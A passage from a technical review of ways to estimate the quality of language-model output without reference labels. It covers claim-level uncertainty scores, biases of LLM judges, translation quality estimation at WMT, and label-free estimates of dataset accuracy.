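The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, which a claim has when it is one link from every sample and two links from every other claim. In the four-claim biography, if the samples contain no other claims, this total is 11, and a claim that all five samples support has a closeness of 1. If the sample that supports the weakest claim also contains the other three, the weakest claim has a closeness of 0.58 and the claim with four supporting samples has 0.85. If that sample lacks the 4-of-5 claim, the figures fall to 0.52 and 0.73. A claim thus scores higher when it appears in the same samples as other well-supported claims, but in both cases closeness ranks the claims in the same order as simple counting.

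### Combining the scores

The simplest overall score is the average, which is 0.75 for the four-claim biography. The minimum (0.2) and the geometric mean (0.63) are lower because they give more weight to the doubtful claim. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the average worked best overall. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation with the share of supported claims by an average of 0.10 to 0.17, because one doubtful claim shows little about the rest. The minimum may still suit a medical or legal text, where a single error can do serious harm.

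Alternatively, a program can act on the individual scores. Uncertainty-aware decoding removes claims whose confidence is below a threshold and has a language model rewrite the text from the remaining ones. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the fourth claim from the biography and raise the average from 0.75 to 0.93. Removing the lowest score always raises the average, so the increase alone is not evidence that the text is more accurate, and labels are needed to check that.

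### Tests on five models

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on the 500 biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For each prompt, they took one answer to score and ten more samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each piece by checking it against the subject's Wikipedia article.

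The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models, using the best version of each method. The last column gives the number of extra language-model calls for a typical answer with 5 sentences and 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Claim graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
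| Question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentence against whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Sentence against closest sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Questions about each sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 | 65 |

The best claim score for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Comparing claims with whole samples scored highest in three of the ten model-dataset combinations and within 0.01 of the best in the others. The entailment comparisons took about 2.5 hours per dataset on one graphics processor, versus 7.5 hours for the graph and half an hour for sentences. Using more than five samples brought almost no gain, so six extra calls may be enough.

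The simple method probably does so well because the graph contains little extra information. Every link comes from the same entailment decisions, and the more elaborate formulas often leave the order of the claims, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, as in the biography example. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer graph method that may do better. It arranges claims and samples into nested groups and measures how hard it is to reach a claim by moving at random along the links. For DeepSeek-V3.1, its AUROC was 0.81 on biographies and 0.85 on other questions about people and things, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for a version of semantic entropy. The gains for Gemini 3 Flash were 0.03 and 0.01. The comparison did not include closeness centrality, so it doesn't show how much the nested groups add to a simpler graph.

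Questions about single claims did badly because many of them have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked for her profession can correctly answer "comedian", "writer" or "presenter", but the question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. A sentence that lists all her professions leads to a better question, because the right answer is the complete list. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger pieces that each contained several claims.

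Asking a model to state its confidence in each claim gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.69. Training might improve these scores. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim as it reasons, matches these confidences to correctness, and leaves out claims whose confidence is too low. This would avoid resampling, but the training needs labeled claims.

Scores for whole answers were less reliable than scores for claims. On biographies, the average of the claim scores from plain entailment correlated with the share of supported claims at between 0.56 and 0.73. On the science and geography questions, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.50. Length-normalised sequence probability correlated at only 0.03 for both Gemini models, even on biographies.

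All these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. A true claim counts as an error if the article omits it. Their human audit suggests that a web-based checker also rejects true claims. Among claims on which two annotators agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

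### What filtering removes

Removing the less certain half of all claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it also removed more than a third of the correct claims. Of every 100 claims, 72 were right and 28 wrong before filtering. Afterwards 50 remained, about 45 right and 5 wrong, so the filter had removed about 23 wrong claims and 27 right ones.

Filtering by agreement tends to remove obscure facts, which often appear in only a few samples, and keep well-known ones, which recur in most samples and are easiest for a reader to find elsewhere. The rewritten text also contains no sign that anything is missing, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that it may seem more trustworthy than it is. Their software keeps the original answer and all the claim scores. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would preserve the content and let readers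 decide whether to trust it.

Choosing the threshold requires some labelled claims because the scores are poorly calibrated, with a calibration error rarely below 0.1. These claims can come from another subject. For Llama 4 Maverick, moving a threshold between biographies and the science and geography questions lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.028. A threshold chosen for one scoring method worked less well for another.

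Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for keeping claims that meets a target, such as 90% of answers containing only supported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied it to answers based on several retrieved documents, using two models and three question sets. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported. With a 90% target, 89% to 91% were fully supported, but only 20% to 60% of the claims remained, and 22% to 68% of the answers lost all their claims. With a 95% target, 4% to 31% of the claims remained.

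An empty answer contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as fully supported. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) writes out the effect, with $N$ for the event that an answer keeps at least one claim and $S$ for the event that it is fully supported:

$$\Pr(S) = 1 - \Pr(N) + \Pr(N)\Pr(S \mid N)$$

If filtering empties 90% of answers and only half of the others are fully supported, the formula still gives 95%, because it counts empty answers as fully supported. The result is informative only alongside the share of answers that are not empty. With a target of 95%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still answered 51% of trivia questions, and 96% of those answers were fully supported.

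### Long tasks with one exact answer

Correctness labels for ordinary prose depend on how a model splits the text into claims and which source it checks them against. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both choices with a benchmark called SALT, in which a program generates problems that each have exactly one long correct answer. The main analysis covers six tasks: two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting the output of Python code, logical deduction, translating a DNA sequence into its complement, and listing in order all the words of one category in a passage. In a matrix, for example, the smallest unit is one number and a line is one row. A unit is right only if it matches the unit in the same position in the correct answer.

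The study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mainly with scores based on token probabilities. It measured AUROC both across units pooled from all texts and among units within the same text. For many models, the AUROC within a text was between 0.45 and 0.7 for the smallest units, often little better than chance.

The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a model writes a text about an easy subject, with nine right claims and one wrong, and scores every claim 0.9. It also writes a text about a hard subject, with one right claim and nine wrong, and scores every claim 0.3. The AUROC within each text is 0.5, because the right and wrong claims have equal scores. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most of the right claims come from the easy text and most of the wrong ones from the hard text. A scoring method can therefore get a high pooled AUROC by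 separating easy subjects from hard ones, even if it cannot find the errors within a text. Bouchard and colleagues report one AUROC for each model and dataset, so this effect may account for part of their results.

Even with pooled units, whole lines were easier to rank than single units. In the biographies, claims were easier to rank than sentences, so smaller pieces are not consistently easier or harder to rank. The two studies used different scores. A matrix row contains more token probabilities than a single number, which may make its score more stable. But a sentence with five claims gets high support only if a sample backs all five.

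### Errors that lead to more errors

Models were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. The marking could explain some of this pattern, because skipping one unit puts the following ones in the wrong positions. Hard problems also produce both early and late errors.

Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on DNA translation, which swaps A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so changing an earlier letter in the answer doesn't change what the later letters should be. The researchers replaced right letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with right ones, and had the model rewrite a later letter. More errors in the preceding text made the new letter more likely to be wrong. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the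 last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about the 67th letter.

Reasoning made the answers more accurate but the errors harder to find. The study compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models with the same design and size, and also prompted the ordinary versions to reason step by step. Reasoning raised precision, the share of generated units that were right, by 78% relative to the starting value and reduced calibration error by 61%. But it lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right units from wrong ones, by 23%. Step-by-step prompts had milder effects than reasoning training. The higher precision statistically explained the better calibration, so reasoning did not seem to make the confidence scores more informative.

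### Do these results apply to prose?

Exact-answer tasks such as matrix multiplication remove doubt about the labels, but they also remove much of what makes prose difficult. A biographer can choose the facts, their order and their wording, and can leave out a doubtful date. A model multiplying matrices has to fill in every number, and only one answer is correct. Errors on these tasks are mostly slips in calculation or copying, whereas errors in a biography often come from missing knowledge.

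The study offers some evidence about how far its results carry over, though none of its comparisons used ordinary long prose. Its ranking of models by accuracy correlated with three well-known benchmarks at 0.73 to 0.85, but this doesn't show that the confidence scores behave in the same way. The ranking of the scores agreed fairly well with results on competition mathematics, with a correlation of 0.68 for AUROC on whole lines, but only weakly with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

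Other evidence from prose supports the warning about token probabilities. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested several scores on claims in biographies and in texts about other topics. Perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.62 on biographies and 0.55 on the other texts. Support from other samples had 0.83 and 0.72. SALT's near-chance results provide little evidence about comparing claims with other samples, because its main analysis did not test that. Its finding about early errors seems more likely to apply to prose, because a model writing it also builds on what it has already written.

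### Questioning the model about its own text

Fan and colleagues describe how a model writing a biography can give the person the wrong profession and then invent a career to match. Other samples may contain a similar story, so every invented claim has high support. But the model gives varying answers when asked about the profession in a separate conversation.

Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), adds such questions to the usual comparison of samples. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one several times without the original text. It then estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. One minus the average contradiction is the faithfulness $F(c_i)$ of claim $c_i$. An unfaithful claim also lowers trust in the claims that follow it, through the weight:

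$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1 - F(c_j)\big)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly the effect fades. If the claim about the profession has a faithfulness of 0.4, the next two claims are fully faithful and $\lambda$ is 1, the weights are 0.60, 0.22 and 0.08. The paper then defines a claim's uncertainty as its weight multiplied by the share of samples that support it. As printed, this formula gives zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports, so it is probably not the whole calculation.

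Across six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on other topics, compared with 0.841 and 0.714 for closeness centrality and 0.833 and 0.723 for simple support. Most of the gain came from the questions, since removing the effect on later claims lowered the average on biographies only from 0.856 to 0.849 for the four models in a further test. The gains are small for a method that uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. The tests covered only 50 people and 50 other topics, and Fan and colleagues left out samples in which the model refused to answer, although a refusal may indicate missing knowledge.

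The questions failed in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, but they may work here because IUQ checks for contradictions with the text. The answers "comedian" and "writer" differ, but neither contradicts the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. IUQ also still uses the support from other samples, so a badly chosen question does less harm.

### Omissions, structure and usefulness

All these methods score what a text contains, not what it leaves out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) separates factual precision, how well evidence supports the claims in an answer, from factual recall, how fully the answer covers the important facts. To measure recall, it retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts from them. If the list for the four-claim biography has ten facts and the text covers three of them, recall is 0.3. Removing an unsupported fourth claim would raise precision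 from 0.75 to 1 but leave recall at 0.3. Measuring recall requires outside documents because agreement among samples can't reveal a fact that all of them omit.

True claims can also be irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from methods that wrote at length. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. These figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims that the model removed as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant.

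Averaging claim scores also ignores structure. Putting the sentences of a biography in random order would barely change the average, even if the result were hard to follow. Splitting text into claims can lose the link between facts. "The minister resigned, so the bank collapsed" may become two true claims, with no check on whether the resignation caused the collapse. Clarity, organisation and usefulness to the reader require other measures, which the next section covers.

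## How can style, usefulness and other qualities be estimated without a reference?

Agreement among samples shows which replies a model tends to give, but not whether they are useful. Suppose a customer asks how to cancel a subscription before it renews on Friday, and a model replies, "Subscriptions renew automatically. Customers who no longer want one can cancel it." Both statements are true. If the model gives much the same reply ten times, the semantic entropy is zero and the other samples fully support each claim, but the customer still doesn't know how to cancel. To judge usefulness, a person or another program has to compare the reply with the request. The usual substitute for a human reader is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs.

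### How a judge produces a score

In the simplest set-up, the judge reads the request, one output and a description of the quality to look for, and returns a number. Garland and Berger (2026) score translations this way in *Pterodactyl*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, scores each passage without listing errors or explaining the score. To save money, the program sends up to 20 passages in one prompt.

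In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and answers "A", "B" or "tie". This works well for choosing between two outputs, but the winner may still be poor. It also takes more work as the number of outputs grows, since each may have to be compared with every other.

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, each scored from 1 to 5. The reply about the subscription might get 5 for accuracy and 1 for completeness, which would show that it is accurate but leaves out too much. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent, 2026) describes TransRubric, a translation rubric that requires the judge to list each error with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100.

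Whole-number ratings produce many ties. If the provider returns token probabilities, a program can calculate a finer score from the probability $p(k)$ of each rating $k$:

$$\bar{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for one text, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most probable rating is 4 for both texts, but the average ratings are 4.1 and 3.7. Averaging is likely to help less when the judge reasons before it answers, because reasoning tends to put nearly all the probability on one rating, as it does with fixed labels.

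The same probabilities can show which ratings are shaky. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a rating survives arguments against it. With $n$ possible ratings, the judge first writes $n$ assessments, each arguing for a different rating. It then reads each assessment in turn, and the program records the probability $p_{ij}$ of rating $i$ after the argument for rating $j$. The average for rating $i$ is:

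$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

The method treats the judge's original rating as reliable only if that rating's average probability passes a threshold and no other rating's does. Suppose the options are "good" and "bad". If "good" has a probability of 0.95 after the argument for it and 0.85 after the argument against it, its average is 0.90. If the second figure is 0.10, the judge has followed whichever argument it read, and the average is about 0.53. In tests with three open models on five datasets, the ratings treated as reliable matched human ratings more often than the others did. The method requires many calls to the judge (30 for a five-point scale), and the researchers used human ratings to search for the best threshold.

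### Order, length and formatting

A judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to quality. Soumik measured this with pairs of answers that should have been judged a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and calls the rest a tie has a length bias of 0.40.

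| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The longer answers were about 2.8 times as long as the shorter ones but added no facts. Three judges preferred the longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five judges could still recognise a complete answer, choosing the full version in 88% to 100% of pairs when Soumik cut an answer to about 40% of its length.

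The formatted answers used markdown, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, while the others gave the same content in plain prose. Formatting might make a text easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. The gap is wide, though two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely.

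Order bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, far below what earlier studies had reported. That test was easy, though, because the two answers were identical and a judge only had to detect this to call a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ but are close in quality. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the pair.

### How well the remedies work

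The standard remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik compared this with a rubric, an instruction to reason step by step, and all three together. The next table gives the average agreement with human verdicts across the five judges. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from chat models, while LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that is superficially appealing.

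| Remedy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both orders | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Swapping the order lowered agreement on LLMBar because each pair there has a clear winner, so every tie counts as a mistake, and some ties replaced correct verdicts. A system that sends ties to a person would lose less than the table suggests, since a verdict that changes with the order is reasonable to check.

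The averages also hide large differences between judges. Using all three remedies raised agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Flash had the highest final agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude reached 69.5% at about 15 times the price. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need different remedies.

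A remedy can improve agreement without removing a particular bias. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both remained strongly biased. No remedy reduced length bias for every judge. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the texts, but this isn't possible when formatting is part of the task, as with a request for a table.

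### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, is harder to measure than length bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text is better. In Soumik's first test, which compared answers by Gemini and Claude, judges did not consistently favour answers from their own model family. But the answers could have differed in quality, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference.

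Being told who wrote a text can also sway a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's shifts verdicts in both directions. Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible first step, although a judge might still recognise a familiar style.

A developer can also choose a judge from a different family than the writer. *CARE* (2026) warns that combining scores from several judges can compound their biases. If three judges all favour long answers, a majority vote among them will too.

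### Quality estimation in translation

Translation companies faced this problem long before chatbots. They want to know which pages can go out without a human check, but a new page has no reference translation. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2004 that predicted whether a translation was right or wrong, and work from 2009 onward that predicted a graded score, a task researchers called quality estimation.

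Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) showed that translation quality can be estimated from the system's own behaviour, without human ratings. One of their signals, lexical similarity, measures how much the wording overlaps when the system translates the same sentence several times. It is a precursor of the consistency scores in earlier sections and, like them, misses errors that a system repeats every time.

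COMETKiwi22, a trained metric from 2022, uses the source text and its translation to predict the score a person would give. It needs no reference translation, but it was trained on human ratings, so it still depends on labels. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built a newer metric by training Google's open model Gemma 3 on public data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests translation systems every year.

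In the latest contest, WMT26 (2026), annotators saw three translations of a passage side by side, marked the errors and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. The contestants had to predict these scores. *Hy-MT3* reports the official results for eight language pairs and adds a result for Tencent's own TransRubric. The passage column shows how well differences between predicted scores matched differences between human scores. The system column shows agreement about which of two translation systems is better. A perfect evaluator would have 1 in both columns.

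| Evaluator | Uses a reference? | Passages | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, official entry | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 (trained metric) | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF (overlap of character strings) | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly with Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi22 (trained metric) | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

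The choice of judge mattered much more than the rubric. TransRubric scored 0.008 higher on passages and 0.004 lower on systems than the official entry that used the same model. In the figures in Tencent's report, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, did worse than chrF, which only counts strings of characters that the translation shares with the reference. This contradicts the report's conclusion that all the judges clearly beat conventional metrics.

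Large language models did less well as judges a year earlier. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were strong at ranking whole systems, but that reference-based metrics beat them on single passages. Better models probably explain part of the change. Weaker references may also have contributed, because WMT26, unlike earlier contests, used machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. A metric that compares texts with a flawed reference will penalise good translations that differ from it.

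It is easier to rank systems than to score individual passages, because random errors cancel out over many passages. This may be why Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than trained metrics did. A company deciding which page to publish needs passage scores, which are less accurate.

WMT26 added a task for that decision, in which contestants judge only whether a passage is free of errors. They must turn a score into a yes or no, and the best threshold depends on how strict the annotators are. Garland and Berger defined error-free passages in older data as those with no marked errors and a human score of at least 85. They could not know whether the 2026 annotators would apply the same standard, so they looked for a prompt whose accuracy varied little when the threshold changed, even if another prompt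 had slightly higher peak accuracy.

### Predicting a score with a range

Hsu and colleagues extend quality estimation to summaries, code, answers to questions and other long outputs. Their task, also known as performance interval estimation (PIE), is to predict the score that a text would get from a metric that needs a reference, and to give a range around the prediction. If $m(y, g)$ is the metric's score for text $y$ given the missing reference $g$, the range from $\ell$ to $u$ should satisfy:

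$$\Pr\big(\ell \le m(y, g) \le u\big) \ge 0.95$$

A prediction of 0.80 may be enough to accept a text if the range is 0.79 to 0.81. If the range is 0.60 to 1, the text could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

The study compared two methods on 11 datasets. In the first, a program samples three outputs for the same input and measures their similarity. A regression model trained on earlier outputs with known scores then uses that similarity to predict a score and a range. In the second, an LLM judge reads up to 16 scored examples in its prompt and predicts the score and range directly. Both methods need labels, because someone has to supply a reference for every scored example, and each new metric needs its own scores.

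With 16 labelled examples, regression had an average error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the judge (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Training on the full sets lowered regression's error to 0.14. Both methods gave ranges that were too narrow. The ranges should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but did so about 79% of the time for regression and about 44% for the judge.

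Part of regression's advantage comes from metrics that barely vary. Nearly all the summaries had similar fluency scores, so a method that learned the usual value could predict fluency with an error of 0.02, while the judge's error on fluency was between 0.32 and 0.36. The judge was Llama 3.2 11B, a small model from 2024, so we can infer little from the comparison about the models that led WMT26. On one dataset with human ratings, regression based on the model's stated confidence had an error of 0.26, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the judge.

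Similarity between outputs can predict quality because outputs that differ widely are often a sign of a difficult input. A regression model can learn how much quality falls as the outputs become less similar. This method gives all three outputs for an input the same score, so it can help decide which inputs need attention but not which output to keep. A few labels can correct a judge's average score over a whole dataset, as a later section explains.

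### Asking the writer to check its own work

Many systems have a model write a text and then review it. The review is hard to interpret if the model applies one standard when writing and another when checking. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested 10 models on 491 concepts from general knowledge, medicine, finance and other professional work to measure how often the two standards match.

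In each test, a model produces something with a required property and then, in a separate prompt, checks whether the output has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves its own question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of a concept and listed its attributes, but when reviewing the example, it said that not all of them applied. These tests need no ground-truth labels because they compare the model's outputs only with each other.

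Some tests are easier to pass by luck, so the study corrects the observed agreement $C$ for the agreement expected by chance, $c_0$:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

A model that agrees with itself in 80% of yes-or-no checks, where chance gives 50%, scores 0.6 after correcting for chance. The models averaged 0.89 on this corrected score when they had to give one valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they had to list several.

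The researchers measured how often each model repeated errors that doctors had confirmed in models' medical answers. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.1 increase in agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating an error.

This finding applies to choosing between models. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept did not predict errors on that concept, so the measure can't identify bad answers. With only ten models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern, and much of it depended on one test about incomplete reasoning. A model that approves whatever it reads would also pass many of the checks, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from this tendency.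 The result still undermines self-review as a safeguard, because a model that approves its own work may be repeating the misunderstanding that produced the error.

### When competent people disagree

All these methods aim to match a human rating, but people may rate the same output differently. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which ten professional annotators each gave 651 translations between Chinese and English a score out of 100. Their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with about 3 for ten runs of TransRubric on the same translation.

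Tencent presents this as evidence that the judge is more consistent than people. But it compares two different things, disagreement among ten readers and noise across ten runs of one judge. The report's other comparison is more informative. Language experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them, and the judge matched the resulting preferences in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average professional annotator. Three of the ten annotators did better than the judge.

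People who rate the tone of a eulogy or the humour of a speech don't share a source text, as translators do, and they may want different things. Their average score can therefore differ from what any of them thinks. Suppose 100 people rate a joke in a eulogy, and half give it 1 out of 5 while the other half give it 5. The average is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 3.4, and no one gave a rating in that interval. Adding more raters with the same split would narrow the interval, but the average would still be just as far from everyone's rating.

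A rubric helps when people agree on how to score each criterion but weigh the criteria differently. The experts in an earlier section agreed far more about whether a summary was faithful to its source than about whether it was relevant, so a system could report the two scores separately and let each reader decide how much relevance counts. If people disagree about a single criterion, such as whether the joke belongs in the eulogy, the evaluator has to state whose judgment the score represents or report how opinion divides. The same applies to comparisons. If 55 of 100 readers prefer draft A and 45 prefer draft B, a judge that always answers "A" agrees with the majority every time, but an editor needs to know that readers split 55 to 45.

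## Can accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset be estimated?

Someone who plans to use a model to label 10,000 new customer complaints may only need to know how many labels will be wrong, not which ones. Random errors in individual scores cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic errors don't, so every method of estimating accuracy without ground-truth labels must assume something about the systematic errors.

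### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose a model marks 60 of 100 reviews as positive and 40 as negative. Its accuracy is 100% if the true labels all match its outputs and zero if they are all the opposite, but the reviews and outputs are the same in both cases. Other labellings give every accuracy in between, and the unlabelled data provide no evidence for one labelling over another.

Labelled data from elsewhere helps only if we know how it relates to the new data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they also determine how likely each true label is for each new input. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the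 task itself.

An invented example shows how two reasonable assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates. A classifier marks a review as negative if it contains the word "cheap". In the old data, half the reviews were negative. The word appeared in 90% of the negative reviews and 40% of the positive ones, so the classifier was right 75% of the time. In the new data, the word appears in 80% of all reviews, up from 65%.

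Perhaps more customers are unhappy, but happy and unhappy customers each use the word as often as before. Statisticians call this label shift. In that case, 80% of the new reviews are negative and accuracy has risen to 84%. Or perhaps the shop now sells cheaper products, so the word is more common, but a review containing it is as likely to be negative as before. This is covariate shift, and accuracy would have fallen to about 73%. The text of the new reviews is the same in both cases. In a similar example, Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier.

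### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest method averages the model's confidence over the new data. If three answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The method assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated on the new data, but post-training and reasoning often damage calibration. In the earlier tests on lettered options, the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B would have been 11 percentage points too high without reasoning and 22 points too high with it.

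Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which carries a threshold over from labelled data. With $s(x)$ for the model's confidence on input $x$, it chooses the threshold $t$ so that the share of labelled examples below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new examples at or above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy:

$$\Pr_{\text{old}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = \text{error rate on old data} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \Pr_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) \ge t\big)$$

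Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 labelled reviews, and its confidence is above 0.65 on 80 of the 100. If its confidence is above 0.65 on 70 of 100 new reviews, its estimated accuracy on them is 70%. The labelled reviews above the threshold don't have to be the ones the model got right, because only the totals have to match. Overconfidence doesn't distort the estimate if it is the same on both datasets, because the threshold will be higher to account for it. The method assumes that the same threshold also fits the new data.

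In tests on image and text classifiers, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The new data differed from the old through changes such as added noise or new subgroups within the same categories, but the task stayed the same. Language models often have to handle a different task, and a threshold set on trivia questions may be useless for law questions.

### Learning from other tasks

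*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a small model that learns how confidence relates to accuracy.

1. A language model answers the questions in many labelled datasets, and a program records its confidence in each answer and its accuracy on each dataset.
2. The program sorts the confidences for a dataset and summarises them as 20 or 100 evenly spaced percentiles, called a confidence profile.
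3. A small regression model, called a meta-model, learns to predict a dataset's accuracy from its profile.
4. For a new dataset, the program computes the profile without labels, and the meta-model predicts the accuracy.

The study used 91 datasets and four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the OPT and LLaMA families. The next table gives each method's average error in percentage points, as a range over the four models. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The first row uses the best of three meta-models in each case, which slightly understates the method's error because choosing the best one requires labels.

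| Method | MMLU | Other multiple-choice questions | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-model on confidence profiles | 3.8–5.4 | 2.5–11.0 | 5.8–8.1 |
| Average accuracy on the other datasets | 3.5–9.9 | 10.3–11.5 | 8.4–18.0 |
| Average confidence | 5.1–8.4 | 6.9–13.4 | – |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 3.9–14.1 | 2.7–14.0 | – |
| Carried-over threshold (ATC) | 20.3–24.7 | 24.1–37.6 | 30.3–32.2 |

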